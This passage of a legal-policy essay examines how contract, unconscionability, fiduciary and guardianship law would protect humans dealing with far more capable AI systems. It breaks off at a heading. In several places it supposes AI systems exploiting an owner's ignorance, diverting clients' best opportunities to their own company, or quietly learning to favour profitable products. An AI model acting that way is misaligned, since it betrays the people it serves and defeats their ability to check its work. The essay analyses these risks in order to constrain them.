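Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, gave the standard economic defence of letting buyers stay silent about what they know. A buyer who has to reveal information before a sale loses the profit from having it, and will stop paying to find things out. Kronman therefore argued that the law should let people stay silent about information they acquired by deliberate search. A duty to disclose does less harm when someone came across the information by chance, such as by overhearing it on a bus, because they needed no reward to acquire it.

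Kronman's main example resembles the farm sale. *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs* (Borden, 2008) recounts how Texas Gulf Sulphur surveyed land in Ontario from the air and saw signs of minerals under a farm. The company paid the owner's estate $500 for an option to buy the mining rights for $18,000. The deposits were worth about $1 billion. Kronman thought the company should be free to keep quiet about what it had found, because otherwise nobody would pay for surveys.

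Superior intelligence fits neither category well. An AI that works out where the lithium is has not found it by chance, and Kronman wrote that his rule rewards "the intelligence and industry" of the better-informed party. But his argument is about giving buyers enough incentive to search, and how much they need depends on what the search costs. Suppose that surveying a farm costs $10,000, and that one farm in fifty has ore that adds $1 million to its value. The buyer must keep at least $500,000 from each find, on average, to pay for the 50 surveys it takes. If an AI can survey a farm for $100, the buyer needs to keep only $5,000. A duty to reveal everything would still remove the reason to search, but a rule that gave the owner most of the gain would not. Texas Gulf's sellers had kept 10% of the profits, which brought them some $100 million. The AI's developers also have to recover the cost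 of building it, though they could spread that cost over many other uses.

Some information moves wealth between the parties without creating any. Kronman argued that Organ's purchase helped bring news of the peace to the market. The legal scholar Robert Birmingham replied that the public had the news within about an hour and a half of sunrise, so Organ only moved money from Laidlaw's side to his own. Tuzet's *Mistake in Contract* combines Kronman's distinction with one between productive and redistributive information. On that view, the law should protect deliberately sought information if it is productive, but require its disclosure if it merely redistributes wealth. Under this rule, an AI could profit from finding lithium, but not from learning a day early that a railway station was coming.

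Owners can partly protect themselves by asking buyers what they know. The legal scholar Saul Levmore noted that a seller can ask whether the buyer knows anything that would lead the seller to raise the price by 10% or more. A lie would be fraud, and refusing to answer would reveal that the buyer does know something. Levmore thought such questions would be so damaging to people who search for information that the law should let them lie in response. Asking a very capable AI "Do you know anything about this land that I don't?" is useless, because it could always truthfully say yes. The question about price gets an informative answer, unless the buyer's company negotiates through an agent that doesn't know what the company knows, and the law excuses the company because of the agent's ignorance.

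The political scientist Kim Lane Scheppele was more concerned with people who wouldn't think to ask. She calls a secret *deep* when the other side never imagines it exists. Organ's secret was *shallow*, because Laidlaw's partner suspected there might be news. According to the review *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, her theory is that courts should require people to disclose deep secrets, and also shallow ones when the two sides' starting positions give them unequal chances of finding out. That would oblige a superhuman AI to disclose almost everything that mattered to a human seller, and Kronman's objection would then apply in full.

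American courts sometimes cancel a contract because one side was mistaken and the other knew it. Klass (2025), in *Disclosure*, argues that silence is best understood as one consideration in such cases, not as a separate defence. But mistake doctrine is poorly suited to owners who know they are outmatched. An Arizona estate sold two paintings for $60, and the buyer resold them for more than $1 million. The court let the sale stand because the estate had been aware that it didn't know what the paintings were worth. Almost any human selling to an AI would be in the same position.

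### Deals that exploit someone and still help them

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would probably have let the farm sale stand. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is just. His best-known example is a basketball season in which a million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, and no fan can object to the result because they all chose to pay. Nozick also thought that people need not justify having their skills, as Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson note in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On* (2025). On this view, an AI that bought the farm without lying or making threats would be entitled to its bargain.

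The difficulty is saying which steps are just. Nozick excluded fraud, but if a lie can make a sale unjust, it isn't obvious why an enormous gap in understanding can't. Kronman later pressed this point against libertarians, arguing that any account of voluntary exchange needs a rule for which advantages people may use against each other, and that choosing the rule is already a decision about how to distribute wealth. Chamberlain's fans also knew what they were getting for their 25 cents, while the farm's owner knew what she would receive but had no idea what she was giving up.

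Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) is more helpful here because it allows that a deal can exploit someone who agrees to it and gains from it. For example, a tug's crew might find a ship sinking and demand most of the cargo's value for a tow that costs them little. The ship's captain would be foolish to refuse, but the crew would still be taking unfair advantage. Wertheimer proposed comparing such a price with the one in a competitive market, where nobody could profit from the other side's special weakness.

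Suppose the farm was worth $500,000 to its owner, so she gained $50,000 by selling it. If several buyers who knew about the lithium had competed, she would have received $900,000. By Wertheimer's test, the AI may therefore have exploited her even though it made her better off.

One objection is that the AI could have ignored her. She would then have been $50,000 worse off, and nobody would have accused the AI of wrongdoing. Wertheimer took this objection seriously and separated whether a deal is wrong from whether the state should forbid it. A ban on cheap purchases could leave her with no buyer.

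It is also unclear how much a court should assume the rival buyers in the imaginary market know. $550,000 is a generous price if they are humans who have never heard of the lithium, but a very low one if they are AIs. Comparing the price with what AIs would pay seems more relevant in an economy full of AIs, but a court would need another AI to estimate that amount.

### A long run of valid contracts

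Nozick's principle also implies that no series of just exchanges, however long, can end in injustice. But this guarantee fails if any step was unjust. If one transfer in a hundred involves an undetected deception, property that has changed hands a hundred times has only about a 37% chance of a history free of deception, even though every contract may have looked valid. Nozick accepted that past wrongs call for correction, but gave no detailed account of how to correct them.

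He also accepted a limit on the outcome of fair purchases. For example, nobody may buy up all the drinkable water, even if each purchase is fair, if that leaves others worse off than if nobody could own it. This limit would protect humans from destitution if AIs bought all the land, but that baseline is so low that humans could still lose their share of the wealth, or most of a fortune.

Rawls worried instead that many separate agreements, each of them fair, could over generations undermine the conditions that had made them fair, for instance by concentrating wealth until some people had no real alternatives. The parties to one contract can't foresee or prevent this, so he relied on institutions such as taxation to preserve those conditions.

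*Contract as Voluntary Commutative Justice* takes up Aristotle's idea that a court should enforce an exchange when it is both voluntary and economically fair. If both sides always gave equal value, no series of exchanges could reduce anyone's wealth. Owners' share of total wealth could still shrink because AIs earned and saved more, and according to the article, contract law cannot remedy unjust distribution. A court could in principle remedy losses from unfair prices, but only if somebody brought a case.

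### Doctrines that compare the parties

Stone observes in *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle* that which inequalities should matter in law depends on one's theory of contract. In practice, courts assess inequality in several ways.

Under the doctrine of *undue influence*, a person can cancel a contract or gift if the other side improperly dominated their decision. They can prove this directly or rely on a presumption, which English courts apply if the person placed trust and confidence in the other side and the transaction calls for an explanation. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client, the law assumes that one side has influence over the other. Once undue influence is presumed, the trusted party has to show that the other person decided freely, usually with evidence that they had competent independent advice.

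*Unconscionable dealing* does not require a relationship of trust. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* describes the leading Australian case. In 1977, a man asked his elderly parents, who had migrated from Italy more than forty years earlier, to guarantee his company's debts to the bank. The company was insolvent, though he lived in great style. The parents believed they were risking $50,000 for six months, but the guarantee had no limit on amount or duration, and the bank later demanded $239,830.85. The bank's manager had come to their home for the signatures. He corrected the father about the six months but explained nothing else, though he knew the state of the company's accounts. The bank had even helped the company appear solvent by choosing which of its cheques to refuse.

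In 1983 the High Court of Australia set the guarantee aside. Under Justice Mason's version of the test, the weaker party must be at a *special disadvantage* that seriously affects their ability to judge their own interests, and the stronger party must take unfair advantage of it. The stronger party only needs to know facts that would make a reasonable person suspect the disadvantage. The bank could have protected itself by telling the parents about the company's position and making sure they had independent advice.

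Scholars disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Justice Deane wrote that once the weaker party proves an evident disability, the stronger one has to show that the deal was "fair, just and reasonable". Liew and Yu read this as moving the whole burden to the stronger party. Bigwood and colleagues think the stronger party only has to produce some evidence, and the weaker party must still persuade the court. The answer decides cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. Such cases would be common if one party were a superhuman AI, because a judge might be unable to tell whether its explanation of a price was honest.

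*Consumer law* judges a trader's conduct by its likely effect on ordinary people. Under the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the decisions of the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If the trader could foresee that the practice would mainly affect people vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the court considers an average member of that group instead. Whoever brings the case generally has to prove it, but courts can make traders supply evidence for their factual claims.

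| Doctrine | What makes the deal open to challenge | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Undue influence, proved directly | Improper pressure or domination | The weaker party |
| Undue influence, presumed | Trust, and a deal that calls for explanation | The weaker party proves these, then the trusted party has to answer |
| Unconscionable dealing | Special disadvantage, knowledge of it, and unfair advantage | The weaker party, though the stronger one may have to show that the deal was fair |
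| Unfair commercial practices | Conduct likely to distort an average or vulnerable consumer's decision | Mostly the consumer or regulator |

### If the gap alone is enough

Undue influence would often apply if an AI became an owner's trusted companion or adviser and then arranged a sale to the company that ran it, but rarely if an AI openly bargained for itself.

The average consumer is a useful standard because it describes a human, so it would not rise as AIs improved. If an AI could talk almost anyone into a bad purchase, it could mislead the average consumer too, and the practice would be unfair even if nobody in the group was unusually vulnerable. The standard is harder to apply to a message designed for one person, because the average consumer might have ignored it. These rules also mainly protect buyers, while many outmatched owners would lose money by selling.

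The remaining doctrine is unconscionability. A superhuman AI would always know that the human was less able, so a claim would depend on whether the gap in ability itself counts as a special disadvantage. In Australia it probably doesn't, because the cases concern disadvantages such as illness, ignorance, or emotional dependence, as in *Louth v Diprose* (Australian Contract Law), where an infatuated man transferred property to a woman. In *ACCC v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* (Australian Contract Law), a couple needed to sell their business because their daughter was ill, and their landlords knew this and used it to make them drop a legal claim. The trial judge called the couple's position a "situational" disadvantage, but the High Court found no special disadvantage.

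Canada's Supreme Court uses wording that might cover more cases. The court asks whether a person's circumstances compromised their ability to understand the meaning and significance of the terms. The farm's owner understood the words of her contract, but arguably not the significance of selling.

Suppose a court accepted the gap as a special disadvantage. In its 2003 judgment in the landlords' case, the High Court of Australia quoted a parliamentary speaker who assumed that "the vast majority of commercial transactions" would involve no such disadvantage. But every transaction between a human and a superhuman AI would involve one. Each would be open to challenge, and a seller could lose money even on the fair ones, so some sellers would stop dealing with humans and others would charge more. If a repair costs $1,000, one customer in twenty goes to court, and each case costs the seller $2,000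 to defend, the seller has to charge $100 more per repair.

A court could limit this damage by also requiring an unfair result. English and Canadian law already do this, but in Australia a bad price is only evidence that someone took advantage. Deals that AIs made at public prices would then be at little risk of being overturned. The farm sale could still be challenged, which seems right, but the court would have to work out a fair price for land with lithium under it.

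The buyer's state of mind could also be an obstacle. In 2013 the High Court required proof of "a predatory state of mind" when a gambler sued a casino. A company might argue that its AI was only pursuing a low price, and it isn't clear what would prove otherwise. Bigwood and colleagues propose that courts should also set aside deals for "transactional neglect", where the stronger party carelessly failed to take reasonable precautions. This would let a court consider what the buyer did about the owner's disadvantage instead of what the buyer intended, though they did not propose it with AI in mind.

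### Contracts with children

The law already protects a whole class of people it presumes to be outmatched. In England, someone under 18 can usually escape a contract, while the adult on the other side remains bound. The child doesn't have to prove a disadvantage, and it makes no difference whether the adult knew the child's age or offered a good price.

This rule alone would leave children unable to buy food or clothes on credit, so the law makes an exception for *necessaries*, goods that suit the child's way of life and that the child needs at the time. Children must pay a reasonable price for these, whatever price they agreed to. The seller has to prove that the goods were necessary. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a tailor sued a Cambridge student under the age of majority over clothes that included eleven fancy waistcoats. He lost because the student's father had already provided enough clothes.

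A similar law for human owners would make everyday purchases from AIs binding at a reasonable price and leave larger or more unusual deals open to cancellation. Sellers of groceries and repairs would know they could collect that price, so they would have less reason to refuse human customers or charge them extra for the risk. The rule would also be far easier to apply than a test of how outmatched each owner was, if courts could determine a reasonable price. They could do so for most of what a retiree buys, but not for a new medical treatment that only AIs understood.

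It would work less well when owners were selling. A child rarely needs to sell anything, but people without wages might have to sell assets every month to pay for necessaries. The exception would have to cover those sales too, perhaps when the asset had a public price.

Lenders respond to the law on children's contracts by generally refusing them credit or asking for an adult's guarantee. Children under 18 also can't hold legal title to English land, so adults hold it in trust for them. Children can manage under these limits because their parents buy most of what they need, and because they grow up. Human owners would remain outmatched by AIs for life, so if AIs refused to make large contracts with them directly, the owners would always need someone to deal on their behalf.

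## Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care

The law expects much more of someone who deals on an owner's behalf than of a counterparty. Suppose the AI that found lithium under the farm belonged to the company that managed the owner's land. An ordinary buyer could have kept quiet about the lithium, but the company would have to tell her about it before buying the farm. If it didn't, a court would let her cancel the sale.

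The manager in this example is a *fiduciary*, someone with a legal duty to act for another person's benefit. Trustees, company directors and solicitors are fiduciaries too. They owe *loyalty* and usually also *care*, which means managing the property competently. A trustee may be loyal but invest badly, or be skilled but keep the best investments for himself.

### The duty of loyalty

In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court described loyalty in terms of two rules. Fiduciaries must not put themselves in a situation where their own interest might conflict with that of the person they serve, the *principal*. They must also not profit from their position. The principal can waive either rule by giving informed consent.

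Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, applied these ideas very strictly in *Keech v. Sandford* in 1726. A trustee held the lease of Romford Market, near London, for a child. When the lease was about to expire, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not have enforced the terms against a child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. King made him hand over the lease and the profits. King admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person who could not have the lease. But he thought that if trustees could take a lease for themselves when a landlord refused to renew it, they would rarely renew leases for their beneficiaries.

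Under this rule from *Keech*, a court does not have to judge excuses. An AI manager could probably explain persuasively why an investment was unsuitable for its client yet sensible for the company that ran the AI, but the explanation would make no difference.

New York's highest court took a similar view of co-investors in *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928). Morton Meinhard had provided half the money for Walter Salmon to lease and run a hotel on Fifth Avenue for twenty years. Shortly before the lease ended, the landowner offered Salmon a new lease on a much larger site, and he signed it without telling Meinhard. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that people in such a venture owed each other more than "the morals of the market place". The court held that Salmon had received the offer because he managed the hotel, so he should at least have given Meinhard a chance to compete for it. It gave Meinhard almost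 half of the new project. Three of the seven judges dissented, arguing that the venture covered only the old lease.

The same disagreement could arise over what an AI manager learns while working for its clients. Suppose it notices from their accounts that a chain of shops is about to fail, and its company trades on this for its own profit. Cardozo's reasoning favours the clients, but the company could reply, like the dissenters, that it had agreed only to manage their portfolios.

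A manager with many clients also has to choose between them. If an AI manager finds an investment that can take only $10 million, and its clients have $1 billion to invest, most of them must go without. Fiduciaries can serve people with competing interests as long as they choose impartially and have no stake of their own. An AI might be more consistently impartial than a person, but it could also favour the clients who paid the highest fees in ways the others would struggle to detect.

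### Surrendering profits without proof of loss

An owner claiming ordinary damages has to prove a loss, but a disloyal fiduciary must give up the profit, as the trustee in *Keech* had to, even if the owner lost nothing.

English courts are equally strict with outsiders who bribe an agent. In a 1900 case, a seller had secretly paid a firm's buyers £700, or 2.5% of the £28,000 the firm spent on cigars and cigarettes on their advice. A jury found that the prices were not excessive and awarded the firm a farthing, a quarter of a penny. The Court of Appeal held that the firm could recover the full £700 from the seller. Courts assume that a bribe raised the price by at least the amount of the bribe, and they refuse to consider whether it changed the agent's advice, because they could hardly ever find out.

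Lenders asked the Supreme Court to abandon this automatic remedy in 2025. The court declined, partly because proving what the briber had gained would be costly and difficult, which would make bribery less risky.

Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) describes three people whose principal had appointed them to pursue a business opportunity. They pursued it for themselves instead and made about $170 million. They had to give up all of it except a 25% allowance for their work, so they owed about $127 million. Proof that the principal would have agreed to some of the profit if asked would not have been a defence.

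These rules are unusually useful to an owner who knows less than the agent. To recover a secret commission, the owner must show that someone paid it, but need not understand the agent's reasoning or work out what better advice would have earned.

Making an agent surrender a secret profit is a weak deterrent on its own. If the owner discovers a secret profit G with probability p, the agent expects to keep (1 − p)G. To cancel the expected gain, the agent would have to pay G/p in total on discovery, which is ten times the profit if owners discover one breach in ten. Human fiduciaries may also lose their licence or go to prison, which provides some of the missing deterrence.

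### Consent when the owner cannot follow the explanation

Fiduciaries who rely on consent must prove that they disclosed all material facts. In an 1873 case, a company director told his colleagues that he would receive a commission but not that it was much larger than usual, and the House of Lords did not accept this as full disclosure. In a more recent case, shipowners knew that the naval architect negotiating on their behalf was receiving royalties from the shipbuilders. The shipowners had never learned the exact amounts, which were unremarkable, but this alone did not entitle them to reclaim the royalties.

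How much an agent must disclose also depends on the principal. In *Hurstanger v Wilson* (2007), a lender had paid a broker £240 for arranging an £8,000 loan, and the borrowers had signed a document saying that the lender sometimes paid commission. The Court of Appeal thought that such borrowers were likely to be vulnerable and inexperienced, so they needed to know the amount to understand the broker's conflict of interest.

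Almost any owner can understand that their manager earns $5,000 if the owner chooses one fund and nothing if they choose another. But an outmatched owner can't judge whether the first fund is worse, or by how much, so they consent without knowing what the manager's conflict of interest may cost them. Knowing the manager's motive may not protect them much either, since "Sponsored" labels made little difference in the e-book experiment.

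Some conflicts would be hard to describe. A company might train its AI on past conversations that had earned it money, and the AI might learn to favour profitable products without anyone telling it to. If the company didn't know how strong this tendency was, it could not disclose it properly. Under the strict rule, the company would bear that risk, because it must prove that its disclosure was complete.

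Lawmakers could go further and bar outmatched owners from consenting to conflicts of interest. That would block some good deals, such as a manager's offer to pay more than anyone else would for an unwanted asset. The legal scholar John Langbein argued in 2005 that trustees should be able to defend a conflicted transaction by proving that it served the beneficiary's best interests. A judge can usually assess that defence when the trustee is human. If the trustee were an AI and only another AI could tell whether the deal was good, a flat ban might be safer. As a compromise, lawmakers could allow conflicted deals that an independent adviser understood and approved.

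### British car loans

A party does not become a fiduciary just because it outmatches the person it deals with, as millions of British car buyers have found. Most buy on credit, and the dealer usually arranges the loan and receives a commission from the lender. Many buyers heard nothing about the commission or saw only a statement that the lender might pay one.

In three cases that the UK Supreme Court heard together, car buyers argued that dealers owed them a duty of loyalty when finding them loans, so the commissions lenders paid the dealers were bribes or secret profits. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument on 1 August 2025.

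The Supreme Court held that a fiduciary duty comes from an undertaking to put one's own interests aside, which may be express or inferred from conduct. The car dealers had given no such undertaking. They plainly wanted to sell cars at a profit, and offering to find a suitable loan did not change that, just as a wine waiter can advise a diner without promising to ignore the restaurant's profits. Buyers may have trusted and depended on the dealers, but the court reasoned that trust and vulnerability result from a fiduciary relationship and can't create one on their own.

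An AI company could therefore let people become completely dependent on its product and still owe them no loyalty, if it never undertook to be loyal and was obviously acting in its own interest. A company that took control of somebody's investments would find it much harder to deny that duty, because the test is objective and people can become fiduciaries without ever having thought about it.

One of the three buyers, Marcus Johnson, won under a different law, the Consumer Credit Act, which lets courts correct an unfair relationship between a lender and a borrower. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the dealer's commission was 25% of the amount Johnson borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. For every £1,000 he borrowed, he paid about £455 in interest and fees, and the dealer received £250. His documents described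 a choice from a panel of lenders, but one lender had the right of first refusal. Johnson had not read the documents, but the important statements in them were not prominent, and the court doubted that the lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to have understood them. It ordered the lender to pay him the commission with interest.

Johnson recovered as much as a successful bribery claim would have brought him. The remedy for bribery is automatic, but he recovered the money only after the court had weighed the size of the commission, the false impression and his inexperience. Most borrowers would never sue over a car loan, so no court would weigh such facts for them.

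### The compensation scheme

In March 2026, the FCA set up an industry-wide scheme to try to solve this problem. The scheme covers loans made between April 2007 and November 2024, and 12.1 million agreements are eligible (*Motor finance redress scheme*, 2026). Some let the dealer earn more commission by raising the customer's interest rate, a practice the FCA banned in 2021. The FCA expected lenders to pay £7.5 billion if customers took up 75% of the compensation, plus £1.6 billion in other costs. It estimated that resolving the complaints without a scheme would cost firms £6 billion more.

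The average payment would be £829 per agreement, according to *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027* (Ingham, 2026). Borrowers in the worst cases would get the whole commission back, as Johnson did, according to *FCA motor finance redress scheme* (Castle, Arthur and Manchanda). Others would get the average of the commission and their estimated loss, so a borrower with a £900 commission and a £500 estimated loss would receive £700 before interest. Averaging is a compromise between making a fiduciary give up a profit and compensating a customer for a loss.

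Three lenders and the group Consumer Voice have challenged the scheme in court. The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) now carries a notice that lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation under the scheme until the case ends. Wraight (2026), in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*, reports that the hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category, which could change the average payment by less than £10. It asked Barclays to pause the settlements the bank was offering its own customers, and told firms to plan for the possibility of no scheme.

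Someone who took out one of the earliest loans may therefore wait twenty years for compensation. Retirees who live on their savings may not be able to wait that long.

### Advisers and brokers in the United States

American law also distinguishes loyal agents from salespeople, but customers often can't tell them apart. A registered investment adviser is a fiduciary, while a stockbroker traditionally had only to recommend suitable products. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when making recommendations.

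| | Ordinary seller | Broker | Investment adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests come first | The seller's | The customer's, at the time of a recommendation | The client's, throughout the relationship |
| Conflicts of interest | Allowed | Must disclose them and limit some | Must avoid them, or disclose them fully enough for informed consent |
| Watching the investment afterwards | No duty | Usually no duty | Usually a duty, if the client pays for continuing advice |

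An adviser who recommended the worse of JPMorgan's two Microsoft bonds because it paid a higher commission would breach the duty of loyalty, and a broker who did so today would break the newer rule. After an honest sale, an adviser managing the client's portfolio would still have a duty to monitor the bond, but a broker usually would not, even if its value collapsed.

IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* notes that insurance agents have yet another set of obligations. A Labor Department rule would have extended fiduciary duties to advisers who recommend moving money out of a workplace pension, which for many people is the largest financial decision they ever make. The rule collapsed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court.

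An AI product could move between these roles within one conversation. It might explain what a bond is, suggest a particular one, buy it and then offer to monitor it. Each step could bring a different legal duty, and the owner probably wouldn't notice the change.

### How good does the manager have to be?

Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which sets the standard of care for trustees. Trustees must invest as a prudent investor would, using reasonable care, skill and caution, in light of the trust's purposes and circumstances. They normally have to diversify and keep costs reasonable. Courts judge the portfolio as a whole, so a risky investment can be acceptable as part of a sensible mix. A loss doesn't prove a breach, because courts consider what the trustee could have known at the time.

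It is unclear how the duty of care would apply to a superhuman asset manager. Suppose a prudent human could earn 5% a year and the best AI 7%. Over thirty years, $1 million would grow to $4.3 million at 5% and $7.6 million at 7%. If the duty only requires matching a prudent human, an AI manager could leave its client $3.3 million poorer than necessary without breaching it.

The Act already sets a standard somewhat above ordinary human care, because trustees who have special skills, or who were appointed because they claimed to have them, must use those skills. A company that advertised superhuman investing could hardly defend itself by showing that a careful bank manager would have done no better. Common practice isn't always a defence in negligence law either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal court held tug owners liable after their tugs sailed into a storm that a working radio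 would have warned them about, although few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Requiring managers to use the best system available would go too far, however. Every manager without that system would be in breach, and which system is best might change every few months. Switching also costs money, and the best system for a hedge fund may be too expensive or too risky for a retiree. A workable standard would compare the manager with competent AI managers that serve similar clients at similar prices. Unlike the average-consumer test, this standard would rise as AI improved.

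Such a comparison fails if all the managers underperform together, perhaps because they use the same model. The duty of loyalty can then cover some losses that the duty of care misses. If the company could earn its clients 7% but diverts the best opportunities to itself and leaves them with 5%, it breaches the duty of loyalty even though a prudent human would have done no better. That diversion is a leak of about 1.9% a year. If the company instead runs a weaker model to save money, loyalty helps less, and the owner has to rely on care or on the contract.

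### Who owes the duty when the manager is an AI

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't owe a fiduciary duty, and the duty has to fall on a person or company instead. The clearest case is a registered adviser that uses AI to manage its clients' money, because the adviser remains a fiduciary. Since a fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without intending to, the adviser could not excuse an unauthorised profit by saying that nobody had told the AI to seek it.

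It is less clear who owes these duties when several companies are involved. One might train the model, a second build an investment app on it, and a third hold the owner's assets. If the app company undertakes to manage the money, it is probably the fiduciary, but it may be too small to repay a large loss. The company that trained the model has made no undertaking to the owner. If it taught the model to favour its own products, the owner may have to sue it under another area of law.

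The Supreme Court accepted that fiduciary duties must fit the terms the parties agreed, and that very precise terms may leave no room for them. A company could therefore write terms that call its product a tool and make the owner responsible for every decision, even if in practice the owner approves whatever the AI suggests. A court can consider how the arrangement actually worked, but it is reluctant to rewrite a commercial bargain.

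If AIs became legal persons who could own property, as Assadi proposes, they could owe these duties directly. A court could order an AI to surrender a profit, and the AI would have property to lose. It might still spend the money or move it out of the court's reach first, so owners might want the company behind the AI to remain liable as well.

### AI financial advice today

MIT finance professor Andrew Lo thinks AI already knows enough to replace human advisers but lacks a fiduciary duty. He says a promise to put clients first has "no teeth" if the adviser can't suffer for breaking it. IBTimes UK, which reports his remarks, also cites a survey in which 66% of Americans who had used generative AI had asked it for financial advice. Only 38% of affluent investors, and 16% of those aged 70 and over, were even somewhat comfortable with AI in financial services.

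Contract and consumer protection law apply to the companies behind the main chatbots, so the article goes too far when it adds that they owe their users nothing in law. But neither normally obliges a company to put a user's interests ahead of its own. American law defines an investment adviser broadly, as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and it is not settled when a general-purpose chatbot would qualify. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University, called the question of who is responsible "really unresolved".

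The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on part of this problem in July 2023. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) says the rule aimed to stop brokers and advisers from using AI and similar technologies to influence investors for the firm's benefit and to the investor's detriment. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise such conflicts, not just disclose them, which would have helped owners who couldn't understand a disclosure. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) says the agency withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 and does not intend to issue a final version. Existing duties still apply to brokers and advisers who use AI. The proposed rule would not have covered a chatbot company that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

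Lawmakers could instead impose a duty of loyalty on companies because of the service they provide, whether or not the companies had undertaken that duty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin influentially proposed this in 2016 for online companies that hold sensitive information about their users. Such a law would close the gap that the car-loan ruling exposed. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that makes money by exploiting its users' attention can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Their objection is weaker for an asset manager that earns only a fee from its clients, since it has no commissions to protect, but much stronger for a free AI adviser paid by the firms it recommends.

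## Guardianship and theft by guardians

*Guardianship* is probably the closest human parallel to an owner whose wealth is controlled by a far more capable AI. A court finds a person unable to manage their own affairs and gives somebody else the power to do it. The guardian owes fiduciary duties to the protected person, called the *ward*. But the ward often can't check the guardian's work, and can't dismiss the guardian without persuading a judge, whereas a client who loses trust in an investment adviser can usually take the money elsewhere.

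### From petition to annual accounts

Each American state has its own rules, and some call a guardian of property a *conservator*. The usual steps are:

1. Someone, often a relative, petitions a court to appoint a guardian.
2. The person concerned receives notice and can usually appear at a hearing. Some states guarantee them a lawyer.
3. The judge decides whether they lack the capacity to manage their property. This generally takes "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.
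4. The judge appoints a guardian, with power over everything the ward owns or only over certain decisions.
5. The guardian gives the court an inventory of the ward's property. Many also have to buy a *bond*, a kind of insurance that repays the ward, up to a fixed amount, if the guardian steals.
6. The guardian files accounts, typically every year, and the court reviews them.

Under guardianship, a ward keeps title to their property but typically loses the right to sign contracts or to buy and sell real estate, and sometimes the right to vote or marry.

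These steps don't always protect people. *The Political Economy of Conservatorship* (Harris, 2024) describes how a Tennessee judge in 2004 put Michael Oher, later a professional American football player, under a conservatorship while noting that he had no known physical or psychological disabilities. The conservatorship lasted almost twenty years. Oher says the couple who became his conservators had told him it was effectively the same as adoption.

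Guardianship can also use up an estate without any theft, because the ward usually pays for it. Katherine Carter, a Californian with dementia, got a professional guardian after her relatives disagreed about her care. An early set of accounts shows requests for fees of $13,485 for the guardian, $21,604 for a lawyer, and $54,421.50 for the lawyer of Carter's daughter. According to Harris, these fees alone depleted the estate.

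### Theft in American guardianships

By the usual estimate, 1.3 million American adults have guardians, and courts oversee at least $50 billion of their assets. Business Insider traces both figures to Brenda Uekert, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts. The average would be about $38,000 per person, though some guardians have no control over property.

Both figures are rough. A report published by the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs describes the 1.3 million as the best available estimate, based on varying reports from selected states. In *Adult Guardianships*, new cases in 2008 range from 18 per 100,000 adults in Colorado to 166 in Arkansas, a gap that may partly reflect how courts label their cases. Justice in Aging, an advocacy group, blames the poor data on underfunding, old technology and courts that each keep records in their own way.

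The best-known investigation is *Guardianships* (2010) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It examines 20 cases in which guardians stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Courts had failed to screen the guardian properly in 6 of the cases and to supervise the guardian in 12. One Colorado guardian filed no interim financial reports for three years. The court's examiners told the ward's family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the case. A court overseeing an AI guardian might lack the knowledge even if it had plenty of time.

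In Kansas, a social worker was one woman's guardian, therapist and landlord, so he could approve payments from her estate to himself. He and his wife abused residents of their group home for almost two decades, until children on a school bus saw people working naked on the couple's farm. A company whose AI managed someone's money, housing and medical care would have a similar opportunity to pay itself.

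Victims who won in court often recovered little. The table gives the position in 2010 for five of the cases.

| Guardian | Amount taken | Ordered to repay | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, Colorado | $2 million | Over $2.5 million | $4,366 |
| Taxi driver, Missouri | Over $640,000 | $640,820 | Nothing |
| Lawyer, New York | At least $327,000 | $403,149 | Nothing |
| Accountant, Iowa | $167,325 | No order needed | All of it |
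| Lawyer whose secretary stole, District of Columbia | Nearly $50,000 | $97,000, including other losses | About $70,000, by bond companies |

These cases can't show how common theft by guardians is. GAO chose only cases in which a court or agency had already found wrongdoing, so the sample leaves out guardians clever enough to avoid being caught. GAO also looked for large losses or several victims. The figure of about 0.01% that comes from dividing $5.4 million by $50 billion isn't a leak rate, because nobody knows how many other guardians stole.

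GAO examined the subject again in November 2016 and concluded that the extent of abuse was still unknown, as Gurnon reported in *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard*. Officials in the six states it contacted could not even give an exact number of guardianships. AARP's *Adult Guardianship* states that most guardians do their job properly, which is quite plausible but hard to confirm given the same lack of data.

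### The Osage and their guardians

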